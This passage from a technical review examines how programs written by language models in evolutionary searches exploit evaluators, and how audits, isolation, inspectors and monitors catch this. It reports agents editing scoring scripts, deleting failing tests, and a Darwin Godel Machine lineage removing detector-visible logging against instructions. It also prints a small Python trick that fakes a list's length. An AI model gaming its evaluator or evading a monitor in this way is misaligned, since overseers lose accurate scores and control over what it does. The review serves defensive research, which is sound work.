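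Dharna and colleagues call this lying, but the model may simply have failed to follow its instructions. The prompt specified the skills, so a model that restated its instructions in a comment and then failed to carry them out would have produced the same mislabelled puzzles. Either way, a random edit would almost never produce a sentence that another model accepts as a description of the code. ACES is therefore better evidence that language models can reach new kinds of exploit than that they try to.

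A model used as an evaluator can fail even when nobody gives it a misleading description. Rainbow Teaming used evolutionary search to find prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. A prompt's fitness was the probability, as estimated by a second model, that the answer it produced was unsafe. The search found prompts so unusual that the second model began to classify safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that did not produce unsafe answers. Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that a judge that compared answers with each other was more resistant than one that scored them individually. Strange text was enough to cause this failure, so we cannot infer from it whether the operator that produced the prompts understood the evaluator.

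Dharna and colleagues conclude that large general-purpose models "supercharge" the older failures. Some of their evidence comes from reinforcement learning, including a NetHack experiment in which researchers trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, using a reward based on a language model's judgement of what looked like progress. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, but often by eating a mould that caused hallucinations. Monsters then changed their appearance at every step, and the environment counted any monster that looked like the Oracle as the real one. Earlier methods had not found this trick, and the researchers suspected that the language model's guidance had made the search more capable. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not include a random search for comparison, and the language model supplied part of the reward instead of writing the policy.

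Knowledge of how humans do a task can also steer a search away from exploits. In a Minecraft experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, researchers trained one model on a broad collection of human play and another only on the first few minutes of each game, then trained both further with reinforcement learning. The broadly trained model learned to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, which earned the reward but left it without a usable tool. The model trained on early play did not learn this exploit. The researchers suspected that it was better at basic crafting, so it learned to make real tools and earned more reward from them later.

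A language model that writes a lander might similarly start from a sensible braking rule, and a good starting point leaves less to gain from a small exploit. The cache study offers only weak evidence that a good start helps. The run that produced the team's best policy started from a design that already scored about 91.2, adjusted its weights and gained about 0.2 points, with no exploit reported. But the run lasted only 25 iterations, and at the illustrative rate of one slip in 500 edits, the chance of dropping the slice would be only 5%. The good start would also not have removed the incentive, since a policy that kept every token would still have scored more than four points higher.

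More capable models may also be better at respecting limits. Poudel and colleagues recommend models that reason before they answer, because they consider these more likely to respect markers that the software does not enforce. This is advice rather than a finding, since their long run used a model without reasoning and they did not repeat it with a stronger one. The advice also concerns only limits that the model knows about, and an instruction to stay between the markers would not have prevented an accidental deletion inside them.

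### What do benchmarks for coding agents measure?

Recent benchmarks measure reward exploitation by coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code with little supervision. *EvilGenie* (2025) takes programming problems from LiveCodeBench and changes the set-up so that agents can cheat. It looks for cheating with tests the agent cannot see, language-model judges, checks for changes to the test files, and human review. Its introduction cites recent work that found frequent reward hacking by language models in this kind of programming.

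Atinafu and Cohen (2026) test agents on machine-learning projects in which a single test score decides success. Their benchmark separates two ways of inflating that score. In evaluator tampering, the agent changes the code that calculates or reports the result. In leakage, it gains access to the test data or answers while training. Each attempt runs in a fresh workspace, and the benchmark records code changes and which files the agent opens. The distinction between tampering and leakage also matters for evolved programs, because a program that has memorised the test answers can score well even when the evaluator works correctly.

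These benchmarks concern agents that attempt a task, whereas an evolutionary search generates many programs and keeps the highest scorers. Even a low rate of exploitation per program can then become a high rate per search. Suppose each candidate independently has the same chance of exploiting the evaluator:

| Chance per candidate | Chance of at least one exploit in 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|
| 1% | more than 99.9% |
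| 0.1% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 10% |

Switching to a model that exploits the evaluator one-tenth as often would hardly help in the first row but would help a great deal in the second. Real candidates descend from one another, so they are not independent, and an exploit matters only if it scores well enough to survive. Still, a benchmark result that looks reassuring for a single attempt may not be for a search, which makes many attempts.

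The cases above are only anecdotal evidence on whether language models exploit evaluators more often than random edits do. GenProg and the cache search worked on different programs, with different tests and gaps in their evaluators. Weimer does not say how many edits each failure took, and Poudel and colleagues did not run their search with random edits. A direct comparison would give both operators the same starting program, the same number of evaluations and the same deliberately flawed evaluator, then count the exploits among the programs that run. It would need to test more than one flaw, because the result could depend on which flaw the experimenters chose. For example, either operator could delete a slice, but only a language model is likely to write a comment that misleads a judge.

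## Can checking the code catch what the reward misses?

Checking the code can catch faults that the reward misses, but only if someone has thought to describe them. Evolved programs suit such checks because people can read them and software can analyse them line by line. Siboni, Kiamousavi and Scharifi (2026), in *LLM-Driven Heuristic Synthesis for Industrial Process Control*, tried this on programs that control a steel mill. Their checks established three safety properties for all 174 programs they examined, but did not reveal that the best program sometimes stops rolling before the steel is thin enough.

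### A controller for hot rolling

In hot rolling, a heated slab passes between rollers repeatedly until it reaches a target thickness. Before each pass, the program sets how many millimetres thinner to make the slab, how long to wait and how fast to roll. It reads ten numbers, including the slab's thickness, temperature and grain size (the size of the crystals in the steel, which affects its strength). It also receives a mask listing the settings that are physically possible. An episode ends when the slab reaches its target thickness or after 25 passes.

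The reward has five components. The program loses 5 points for each pass. It gains points for moving the grain size towards its target, with extra penalties for undershooting, and gains up to 10 points for using more of the mill's capacity. At the end it can gain up to 25 points for an accurate grain size and up to 25 for an accurate temperature. Fitness is the mean total reward over eight scenarios with different thicknesses, grain sizes, temperatures and equipment limits.

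The search was iterative and selected programs by score, as an evolutionary search does, but it had no population. A language model, usually Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed three strategies, chose one and wrote a program. It then received the program's score on each reward component in each scenario, and tried to improve on the best program so far. Siboni and colleagues ran 52 such searches from scratch, with 730 iterations in total, and later ran 15 searches on a fixed restart schedule.

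The best program scored 55.5, against 41.0 for a deliberately simple hand-written baseline. On a grid of 81 test scenarios not used in the search, it scored 60.9 against 46.7. Its lead shrank only from 14.5 points to 14.2, so the gain was not mainly due to a lucky choice of scenarios.

However, on those 81 scenarios the best program broke the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with four times for the baseline. None of the five reward components penalises this, and the capacity bonus favours heavy passes. A reader of the code could easily miss this specification gap, because the program contains a rule that appears to protect the mill by slowing the rollers when the force exceeds 70% of the limit. The rule apparently reads the force from the previous pass, since the simulator supplies a placeholder before the first one, so it can respond to a heavy pass only after it has happened.

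### Five layers of checks

Reading every candidate takes too long, so Siboni and colleagues automated the work. Their audit has five layers and takes a median of 0.05 seconds per program.

The first layer examines the syntax tree, a diagram of the code's structure, without running the program. Its 29 checks include ones for file access, missing return values and possible division by zero. One check found a program that stored information in a global variable between calls, so its output could depend on more than its current inputs.

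The second layer, interval analysis, calculates the range of values each variable could take. If the thickness is between 5 and 110 mm and the target is between 5 and 15 mm, the difference lies between −10 and 105 mm. The slab is never thinner than its target, so the negative values can't occur, but the analysis includes them because it doesn't track how the two inputs are related. Overestimating the range is safe but produces many warnings. For 55% of the programs, the analysis could not confirm that the requested reduction stayed within the allowed range.

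The third layer consists of 11 written specifications:

| Type | What the specifications require |
|---|---|
| Safety | The reduction never takes the slab below its target, never exceeds the mill's limit and is never negative |
| Monotonicity | A thicker slab gets a larger reduction, smaller grains get a longer wait, and a higher force leads to a lower speed |
| Responsiveness | Each of the three outputs changes with the inputs relevant to it |
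| Consistency | The same input always gives the same output, and small changes in input do not cause jumps |

The fourth layer tries to prove these specifications. It translates the program's arithmetic and branches into logical formulas, and the Z3 solver searches for an input that breaks a specification. If Z3 shows that none exists, the specification holds for every input in the assumed ranges. To prove that thicker slabs get larger reductions, the audit translates the program twice, gives both copies the same inputs except for thickness, and checks whether the copy with the thicker slab can request a smaller reduction.

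The translator cannot handle some parts of Python programs, such as some array operations and calls to helper functions. The fifth layer therefore runs the program on 200 random inputs and seven hand-picked edge cases to check the specifications that Z3 could not settle.

### What do the three proofs guarantee?

Z3 proved the three safety specifications for all 174 programs. The result is weaker than it sounds because the proofs rely on the mask, which allows a reduction only if it does not exceed the mill's limit, the thickness still to be removed or 70% of the slab's current thickness. Any reduction the mask allows therefore meets the specifications, whatever the rest of the program does. The random tests check whether each program actually obeys the mask.

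The proofs also assume that the program returns an answer. In later trials with a reduction limit of 60 mm, beyond the audited range, some programs crashed because they tried to read past the end of the mask.

A program that always requested a reduction of zero would meet all three safety specifications but never roll any steel. Lamport's *Session 9 Liveness* gives the equivalent example for mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes must never use a shared resource at the same time. An algorithm in which no process ever uses the resource obeys that rule.

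Computer scientists therefore distinguish safety properties from liveness, or progress, properties. Informally, a safety property rules out something bad, and a progress property requires something good to happen eventually. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this precise by treating a property as a set of permitted executions. If an execution violates a safety property, it does so at some identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair the damage. With a progress property, every unfinished execution still has some continuation that satisfies it. They proved that every property is the combination of one safety property and one progress property. A list of prohibitions alone therefore cannot express "roll the slab to its target", unless it also sets a deadline. (Under their definition, "finish within 25 passes" counts as a safety property, because a missed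 deadline is visible at pass 25.)

The audit had no deadline or progress rule. The responsiveness specifications would flag a program that always returned zero, but a program could easily satisfy them without thinning the slab. For example, it could request 0.5 mm for thin slabs and slightly more for thick ones, never reaching 1 mm. It would meet every specification about reduction, but the simulator treats any pass under 1 mm as no action, so the slab would not get thinner.

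The audit could not have proved that the force stays within its limit either, because it analyses only the program. The force also depends on the steel and the rollers, so a proof would need a model of the mill. Such proofs are possible for smaller problems. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, describes a language model that writes the weights of small neural networks. A model checker then calculates the probability that the network meets a requirement in a given environment. In all six runs on one complex safety requirement, the method produced a network that met it. Verification therefore does not require readable code. But this method needs an explicit model of the environment's states and probabilities, and a designer would have to simplify a mill considerably to write one.

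### A pass too small to count

The best program did what the imaginary one was designed to do. In one episode, the slab was 5.400015 mm thick and the program requested a 0.5 mm pass. The simulator took no action, so the thickness didn't change, and the program repeated the request until the episode ended.

The printed excerpt of the program shows where the 0.5 comes from. If the grains are no larger than their target, the program thins the slab gently, by a fraction 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. For this slab, that is 0.51 mm, which rounds to 0.5. A separate rule for finishing the slab should have taken over by then, but the program narrowly failed to meet that rule's condition.

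Rounding could explain the margin. Reductions come in steps of 0.1 mm. If the target was 4 mm, 1.400015 mm remained and the largest pass the mask allowed was 1.4 mm. A finishing rule that applies only when a single pass can complete the job would then not apply, because the pass would be 0.000015 mm too small.

The program lost 5 points for every wasted pass, so the fault was not reward exploitation. It apparently never occurred in the eight search scenarios, which had targets of 8 and 12 mm, so there was no selection against it. When Siboni and colleagues tried 42 unfamiliar scenarios, such as thinner targets and thicker slabs, the best program stalled in five.

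A progress rule of one line would have flagged the fault:

if at least 1 mm remains and the mask allows a 1 mm pass, the requested reduction must be at least 1 mm

Under this rule, each such pass makes the slab at least 1 mm thinner, so the program cannot repeat the same useless request forever. The rule does not guarantee success within 25 passes, since a program that took off 1 mm at a time would need 90 passes to roll a slab from 100 mm to 10 mm. The designer might also need a rule against leaving a last sliver of less than 1 mm, depending on how close to the target the slab must be for the simulator to count it as finished.

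This slab was outside the audit's scope, because the mask allows a 0.5 mm pass at this thickness only if the target is 4.9 mm or less, and the audit assumed targets of at least 5 mm. But the audit also missed the same fault within its assumed ranges. With a target of 5 mm, the program requests a 2.0 mm pass at a thickness of 7.00 mm but only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm, which is also too small to count.

Random tests would probably have missed the fault even with the progress rule in place. Judging by the excerpt, a request this small occurs only when the thickness is below about 10.5 mm and the grains are no larger than their target. If at least 1 mm must also remain, only about 1 in 5,000 inputs drawn uniformly from the audited ranges meets these conditions, so the 200 random inputs would have had about a 4% chance of including one.

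A solver is better suited to such rare cases. Siboni and colleagues suggest that the technique they used for the safety proofs could also check the progress rule. This may not work for their best program, because it chooses its reduction in a helper function that the translator cannot follow. The mask does not help, because it also allows reductions below 1 mm.

### When the proof is wrong

The jump from 2.0 mm to 0.7 mm also breaks an existing specification that a thicker slab should get a larger reduction. The audit had originally "proved" that the best program met this specification.

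The error was in the translator. When it could not translate a new value for a variable, it kept the old one. It also skipped some branches it could not translate, along with any return statements inside them. As a result, the reduction was always zero in its translation of the best program. A constant reduction never gets smaller as the slab gets thicker, so Z3 correctly proved the specification, but for the faulty translation rather than the actual program. The same fault had produced proofs for 63 programs and counterexamples for 45. After the repair, the translator could not settle this specification for any of the 174 programs.

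A second proof was empty because its formula for the rule about grains and waiting time compared a fixed expression with itself, so it passed every program. The corrected formula proved the rule for 98 programs. The first version of the paper listed five proofs for the best program, and the revised version lists only the three safety proofs.

Other faults produced false alarms. The random tests used masks that were one entry too short, which made 11 sound programs appear unsafe. The masks also allowed settings that the real simulator blocks, so the audit rejected the outputs of 11 other programs. Two more bugs crashed parts of the audit.

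Siboni and colleagues found these problems by running the audit on all 174 programs instead of only the winner. When every program passes a specification, they may all satisfy it, or the test may be one that cannot fail. A designer can tell which by auditing a program written to break the specification.

### Was more simulation the better check?

Some evidence from the same study favours ordinary testing. Siboni and colleagues ranked the programs by average reward on the 81-scenario grid and again on the 42 unfamiliar scenarios. The two rankings correlated at 0.94 in one pool of programs and 0.67 in the other. The audit's warnings did not reliably indicate quality, since programs with more warnings scored slightly higher in the search.

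A good ranking can still have a seriously flawed program at the top. Despite its stalls, the best program averaged 41.8 on the unfamiliar scenarios, above the baseline's 37.2, so a designer who looked only at the average would still have chosen it.

Siboni and colleagues also tried portfolios of several programs. They started with the program that did best on the 81-scenario grid, then repeatedly added the one that most improved the average of the portfolio's best score in each scenario. For a new job, the operator simulates every member and uses the one with the highest reward. The table shows portfolios of four from the pool that contained the best program.

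| Unfamiliar scenarios | Baseline | Best program | Portfolio of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thicker slabs (6) | 38.6 | 56.9 | 62.4 |
| Thin targets (6) | 33.1 | −17.2 | 49.1 |
| Thick targets (6) | 20.8 | 27.9 | 38.7 |
| Lower reduction limits (6) | 32.5 | 84.5 | 91.4 |
| Higher reduction limits (4) | 13.2 | 34.7 | 34.8 |
| New temperatures (4) | 40.9 | 62.8 | 64.5 |
| New grain sizes (4) | 60.2 | 73.1 | 73.9 |
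| Several changes at once (6) | 59.5 | 26.9 | 53.6 |
| All 42 | 37.2 | 41.8 | 58.7 |

The portfolios removed most or all of the stalls, depending on the pool, without anyone describing a stall in advance. A program that stalls on a job loses points in the simulation, so the operator picks another. This works because simulating a program takes milliseconds per episode and the faults differ between programs. The portfolio in the table still did worse than the baseline when several conditions changed at once. Adding the baseline as a fifth member would fix this, because the operator could then always pick a program with a simulated score at least as high as the baseline's.

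But a portfolio can only avoid faults that lower the reward. Breaking a force limit does not lower it, so the operator may choose a program because it breaks one. Choosing the program with the highest simulated score for each job would also favour any program that exploits a simulator fault. A proof can rule out described faults even if they do not affect the reward, whereas a portfolio can avoid faults that nobody has described if they lower the reward.

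### A specification is also a proxy

A correct proof establishes that a program meets its specification for every input in the stated ranges, which no number of episodes could do. But the specification may not express what the designer wants. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis on training language models to write verified code, distinguishes the *given* specification, which is the only one the verifier checks, from the *intended* one. For example, if someone replaces the requirement that a list be sorted with "true", any list passes.

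The thesis found that models in training exploited structural holes in the problems instead of learning to write sound proofs. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, gives empty specifications a score of zero because one that passes the verifier could otherwise score higher than a meaningful attempt that fails.

Siboni and colleagues audited programs against fixed specifications after the search, so the audit did not affect which programs survived. They propose adding it to the search as a filter, which would remove programs with known faults. But selection could then favour programs that exploit gaps between the specifications and the intended behaviour, just as it can favour programs that exploit gaps in the reward.

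Katz and Peled (2008), in *Model Checking-Based Genetic Programming with an Application to Mutual Exclusion*, evolved programs for two processes that share a resource. A model checker examined all possible executions of each program, and fitness depended on how fully those executions satisfied the specification. Katz and Peled paired the safety rule with several progress rules, including one that a process trying to enter the critical section, where it uses the resource, must eventually get in. They ignored executions in which a process never tried to enter, because these would satisfy that rule without testing it.

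Even so, their fitness function had a loophole. A program that froze completely scored slightly less than one that kept running without getting anywhere, so a mutation could raise a frozen program's score by adding lines that only kept it running. Katz and Peled tolerated this because the extra lines gave later mutations more chances to repair the program. The loophole also did little harm, since only a program that fully satisfied every rule counted as a solution. Runs found a solution 40% of the time for the simplest version of the problem, and 6% and 7% of the time for two harder versions.

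Mutual exclusion has a short specification that experts have studied for decades, but a steel mill has no such specification, and writing one involves the same difficulty as writing a reward. Language models can help with the notation, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that their translations of requirements into formal logic are usually well formed and often wrong in meaning. The progress rule for the mill is only one line long, but Siboni and colleagues proposed it only after they saw the program stall. Reviewer agents, which are language models that read candidate programs for suspicious code, might notice a fault that no rule covers, but they can't prove that a program is correct.

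## How can the evaluator stop exploits from spreading?

The evaluator can stop an exploit from spreading by excluding any program that uses it from becoming a parent. Otherwise the program's inflated score, which would cause only one wrong grade in a single test, lets it produce offspring, and most of them inherit the exploit.

Suppose one program in a population of 100 uses an exploit that outscores everything else. The search fills each place in the next generation by drawing two programs at random and copying the higher-scoring one with a small change. If those changes leave the exploit intact, its share of the population nearly doubles each generation at first. It reaches about 47% after six generations and 99% after nine.

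Oved and colleagues found a takeover of this kind on the scheduling task where a program placed only 3 of 300 transactions. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had its score. Only 3 of 120 runs on this task ended with a winner that used an exploit. But in those three runs the exploit had filled the entire top of the archive, so the auditors had no good program without an exploit to use instead and dropped the runs.

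### A critic before the run

A fault in the evaluator wastes the least work if it is found before the search starts. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who set up more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. Before each launch, they could run the starting program and the evaluator in a sandbox, an isolated area where code can do no damage, and look at the scores and pictures. A critique agent then reviewed the set-up. The agent was a language model whose prompt described exploits that the AlphaEvolve team had already seen.

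The mathematicians found the review helpful, but exploits were still common. One said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The program that redefined the length of a list came from this study. In Python, a trick of this kind takes three lines:

```
class Points(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000000
```

An evaluator that calls `len()` on this list gets a million, no matter how many points the list contains. A reviewer could prevent this by telling the designer to count the points another way, but only if the reviewer thought of it. The study does not count the exploits that the critique agent caught or missed, and it describes the evidence for its tools as limited.

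The participants also ran short trial searches before starting runs of several days. After each trial, they looked at what the search had exploited, changed the evaluator and started again. A trial search tests the evaluator with real candidates, so it can reveal an exploit that nobody has listed. It will miss exploits that take longer to appear, such as the fault that Poudel and colleagues' cache search reached at iteration 1264.

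### Checks while the programs run

The most general protection is to run each candidate in a separate process from the evaluator. For the lander, the simulator would send the eight measurements to the policy's process as plain text and receive one action back. A policy that runs `obs /= 10` would then change only its own copy. The redefined list would also fail, because the evaluator would build an ordinary list from the text it receives.

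Separate processes can still share a disk, as GenProg's deleted answer files showed, so the designer has to restrict access to files as well. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved agent harnesses (the prompts, tools and control code around a language model) to make the model write secure software. Each evaluation normally ran in an isolated container with no network access, and the system restored the scoring files after every edit. When the researchers removed both protections as a test, an agent edited the scoring script, and the run's reported scores were 100% on every measure.

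Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve's customers, recommends several checks that take fewer resources. The table compares them with isolation and output invariants (conditions every valid output must meet).

| Check | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process, restricted files | Changes to the evaluator's memory or answer files | Exploits of a simulator fault, such as Feldt's overflow |
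| Reject code that uses `os`, `sys`, `eval`, `getattr` and similar | The usual ways to delete files or reach the evaluator's variables | `open(path, "w")`, which empties a file; a redefined list |
| Compare locked code with the original | Edits outside the permitted region | The missing slice, when it is inside the region |
| Output invariants | The missing slice, if the evaluator counts the positions returned | Faults that leave the checked property intact |
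| Run twice on the same input | Random guesses that scored well once | Exploits that work every time |
| Reject suspiciously fast runs | Programs that return a stored answer at once | Stored answers after a delay |
| Hide the scoring code from the language model | Exploits that depend on reading that code | Accidents |

The speed check does not suit every task. A legitimate lander policy makes only a few comparisons, so it too can choose an action in microseconds.

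Oved and colleagues' audit shows how much output invariants matter. On a task called PRISM, which schedules requests to a language model, the highest-scoring program in 22 of 120 runs served about 2% of the requests. The evaluator recorded the share served, so a simple limit removed these programs. On two geometry tasks whose evaluators checked every output, none of the 240 runs ended with an exploit. (The tasks differ in other ways, so the checks may not explain the whole difference.)

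Another task, Cloudcast, shows that an exploit can pass several checks. Programs had to plan cheap data transfers across a network, and the evaluator calculated the price from network data that the programs supplied. Two winning programs delivered all the data but understated the price. Rerunning them gave the same false price, and the auditors found the fault only when they compared the supplied network with the real one.

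An evaluator can stop exploits from spreading by calculating the score only from data it holds itself. The evaluator in *Progress over Points* (2025), which scores programs for training a language model quickly, replaces each program's training data, validation data and loss function with its own when the program runs.

The size of the permitted edits also matters. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) found that exploits became more frequent and more subtle when the language model could rewrite a whole file instead of replacing selected passages. One program caught the error raised by an undefined memory limit and kept running without the limit. Yu and colleagues guard against another side effect of free editing. Each of their harnesses contains its own tests, and the easiest way to get past a failing test is to delete it, so the system checks that every test in the parent is still in the child.

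### A second agent reads the code

Vesper, the search system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, has a second coding agent read each candidate after scoring and judge whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper then keeps the programs that the agent flags as exploits out of the pool of parents.

The test problem was to place 26 circles in a unit square without overlaps so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. The best valid total was about 2.636. When GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the programs, the inspector flagged 7.8% of candidates in one configuration and 16.6% in another, where the writing agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. The inspector flagged none of the candidates written by a weaker model. Without the inspector, the stronger model's searches recorded scores above 10 billion.

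Simple geometry is enough to reject such scores. Circles that fit in the square without overlapping have a total area of at most 1, so the squares of their radii add up to at most 1/π. The sum of 26 radii is then largest when all are equal, which gives

sum of radii ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88

After the searches without an inspector, the researchers discarded every program that scored above 3. The best remaining program scored 2.63599 in both configurations. With the inspector, the best scores were 2.63599 and 2.63110. The paper concludes that inspection improved the stronger model's results, but these figures do not show an improvement. Inspection also used part of a fixed budget, so the searches with an inspector tried about a quarter fewer candidates. Inspection might matter more for an exploit that scores 2.7, because a cutoff of 3 would not remove it.

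Vesper's detection and false-alarm rates are unknown, because the study did not compare the inspector's verdicts with verified labels, and it ran each configuration only twice. The zero for the weaker model is probably right, since that model's scores stayed below 2.636 even without inspection. The paper infers that more capable models exploit evaluators more. However, *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train models on machine-learning tasks, reports the problem particularly in its smaller models. A typical exploit was to shuffle the sample answer file and submit it.

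### How accurate are the inspectors?

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) did measure the accuracy of a monitor, which read prompts that GEPA had evolved and flagged those that described a way to cheat. Depending on the task, 78% to 87% of the flagged prompts led a model to cheat at least 40% of the time. Of the prompts that rarely or never led to cheating, the monitor flagged 4% and 5% on two tasks but 54% on the third. Most of those false alarms were prompts that did tell the model to cheat, but the model did not reliably obey.

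A monitor with a stricter threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more cheating. Tightening the threshold of *hacktrace* (2026), a detector of cheating in generated code, reduced its flag rate from 2.3% to 0.2% but also reduced the share of cheating it caught from 84% to 67%.

A detector that catches 84% may be good enough for a single program, but a search gives it many chances to fail, and a single escape is enough to start a takeover. Suppose 26 candidates use an exploit, the average number that Vesper's inspector flagged in one configuration. If each has an independent 16% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84²⁶, or 99%. With a 99% detection rate, the chance is still 23%. Related programs tend to escape or get caught together, so the true figures could be lower.

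False alarms usually do less harm than missed exploits. If the inspector wrongly rejects a random 5% of the programs that don't exploit the reward, the search wastes about 5% of its budget. The loss would be worse if the inspector tended to reject unusual programs, since the best new idea may be one of them.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that language models acting as inspectors sometimes trusted the coding agent's account of its work or dismissed an exploit as poor engineering. The models usually quoted the offending code when their verdicts were correct. Removing comments and descriptions before the review should help with misplaced trust, as it did with the mislabelled puzzles in ACES.

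A designer can measure an inspector's accuracy by planting exploits. Yu and colleagues designed this kind of test for a language model that reads each edit and estimates the risk that the edit works only on the tasks used in the search. They take five real programs and insert one known fault at a time, ranging from an obvious list of task names to a rule that sounds sensible but holds only for those tasks. They also insert sound edits that look suspicious, because an inspector that rejected everything would catch every fault. They describe the design but give no detection rates. Even a good result would apply only to the kinds of fault that were planted.

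Inspecting every candidate may be impractical. Oved and colleagues re-ran a program only when it would have become the best valid one so far, which took about six extra runs per search instead of 200. This is enough to protect the final result of a finished search. While a search is still running, the evaluator must check more programs, because one with an inflated but middling score can become a parent without ever being the best.

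Inspecting programs can be worthwhile even after they pass good tests. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) examined 453 programs for graphics processors that had passed hidden tests and run faster than the standard software. Two language models reviewed the code, and the audit confirmed six exploits.

### Warning signs in scores and behaviour

The evaluator should inspect any sudden leap in the score. The score charts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* mostly rise fast at first and then level off, so a late leap stands out. Krcah's tenfold improvement in jumping was such a leap. A real discovery can look the same, so the evaluator should not reject these programs automatically.

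A score at or above a theoretical ceiling is stronger evidence. The lander's reward formula gives at most 20 + 141 + 100 + 100 = 361 points, for a perfect landing after the hardest push with no fuel burned. An episode that scores higher must involve a fault. A score just below the ceiling can be suspicious too, as it was for the cache policies that kept every token.

The third sign is a reward that rises while a separate measure of the task does not. A lander's evaluator could count safe landings from the craft's position, speed and leg contacts, and plot that count beside the average reward. If the reward rises by 50 points and the count stays flat, the policy may only be saving fuel, or it may have found an exploit. A success rate calculated from the reward, like Guo and colleagues', would not work as the separate measure.

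These signs don't show what a program is doing, so someone usually has to watch episodes to find out. Lehman and colleagues describe a search by Marc Schoenauer that inferred the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The results scored very well on a standard geological criterion, but an expert saw chaotic piles of angular rocks that no geologist would accept. The criterion didn't include this knowledge of what rock formations look like, which the expert had never needed to write down.

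The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve similarly looked mostly at score charts and pictures of what their programs had built, because the programs could exceed 1,000 lines. For a lander, watching all 2,000 ten-second episodes of a small search would take over five hours. A designer could instead watch a few episodes from each new best program, including its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones.

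An evaluator who watches the programs' behaviour can also miss an exploit. In an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, neural networks had to learn from experience which objects were edible and which were poisonous. The best networks chose correctly, but they had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. Food and poison always appeared alternately, so the networks alternated between eating and not eating. The researchers discovered this by examining the networks, and randomising the order fixed it.

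### A perfect score on insecure code

Isolation, invariants and locked files protect the scoring process, but the tests may still be too narrow. Yu and colleagues' clearest example of this comes from SecRepoBench, where a language model fills in missing code in real C and C++ projects. A solution counts as functional if it passes the project's tests and as secure if it blocks one known attack. The starting harness produced code that was both functional and secure on 46.7% of the 30 search tasks.

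In one variant of the search, the model that edited the harness could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any new harness that did not reduce the share of functional solutions. This variant scored 100% on both function and security, but when the researchers inspected the code, it was not secure. The container and the restored scoring files were in place throughout, so tampering does not explain the score.

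Yu and colleagues blame using the same tasks for both feedback and acceptance. The error messages may have revealed enough about each attack for the code to block it without fixing the underlying weakness, but the paper does not describe the code in enough detail to confirm this. In any case, Yu and colleagues base their claims for their main method on held-out tasks.

Programs can evolve to evade a test meant to screen them out. Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication by testing each mutant in a separate environment and deleting any that replicated faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and organisms evolved that stopped replicating when they received them. Randomising the inputs helped only partly, because organisms then performed the tasks that speed up replication only some of the time and often passed the test. Ofria finally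 tracked replication rates along each lineage and removed any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

### When the detector becomes part of the score

Once a detector decides which programs may reproduce, the search no longer maximises the fitness f(π) alone. It maximises

F(π) = f(π) if the detector passes π, and −∞ if it does not

The search selects the highest-scoring program that the detector passes, which may be an exploit that the detector misses. If any such exploit outscores every legitimate program, a longer search is more likely to select an exploit. The detector is part of the proxy that the search optimizes, so the exploits it misses are errors in that proxy.

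*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an extreme case in which the whole score came from the detector. The system evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code, and this experiment aimed to stop an agent from pretending to use software tools. The agent's code added special markers to the log whenever it really used a tool, and the detector counted any markers in the model's own text as faked tool use. One lineage reached a perfect score after two modifications. The second removed the code that logged the markers, although the agent had been told not to change the markers. Such exploits were more frequent when the agent could see the scoring functions.

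A designer can therefore keep one measure out of selection and use it only to monitor the run. Yu and colleagues treat their index of population diversity this way, because an operator that rewrote text at random would raise the index without producing new behaviour. Monitoring still applies some selection if the designer keeps restarting the search until the measure shows no problem, but this involves a handful of choices instead of thousands.

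### Exclude or penalise?

When a detector flags a program, the evaluator can exclude it or lower its score. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends a score of −10,000 or less for programs that fail basic safety checks, and calls the same score an effective penalty for reward hacking. But it also recommends partial credit, even for hard limits. For example, a program that passes four of five tests should score 0.8, because AlphaEvolve ignores programs that get no score, and a nearly correct program may need only one more edit.

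A penalty works only if it is larger than the exploit's gain. Subtracting 10,000 from one of Vesper's scores above 10 billion would leave the exploit far ahead, so the evaluator should replace the score with −10,000 instead. *Frontis-MA1* gives any program flagged by its language-model judge a fixed reward of −0.5 without running it. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models improve agent harnesses, sets all of an attempt's scores to zero if the agent obtained protected answers. It does not penalise failed requests for them, since the agent gained nothing.

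Partial credit makes sense when the evaluator can measure a violation exactly. If the limit is 491 tokens, a cache policy that keeps 500 is closer to valid than one that keeps 4,096, and a graded penalty rewards each step towards the limit. Partial credit is riskier when the penalty depends on a language model's estimate, such as a 60% chance that a program is an exploit, because selection then favours any edit that lowers the estimate, including one that only hides the exploit. Excluding flagged programs gives the search less information about how to hide exploits, but it still preserves any that the detector misses.

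Sometimes the evaluator can remove an exploit's advantage without detecting it. In the cache search, the faulty line was missing a slice and listed the least important tokens first. If the evaluator had used only the first 491 positions, it would have kept unimportant tokens and discarded the important ones. The language model would then have answered badly, and selection would have worked against programs with that line.

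## Which selection rules reduce over-optimisation?

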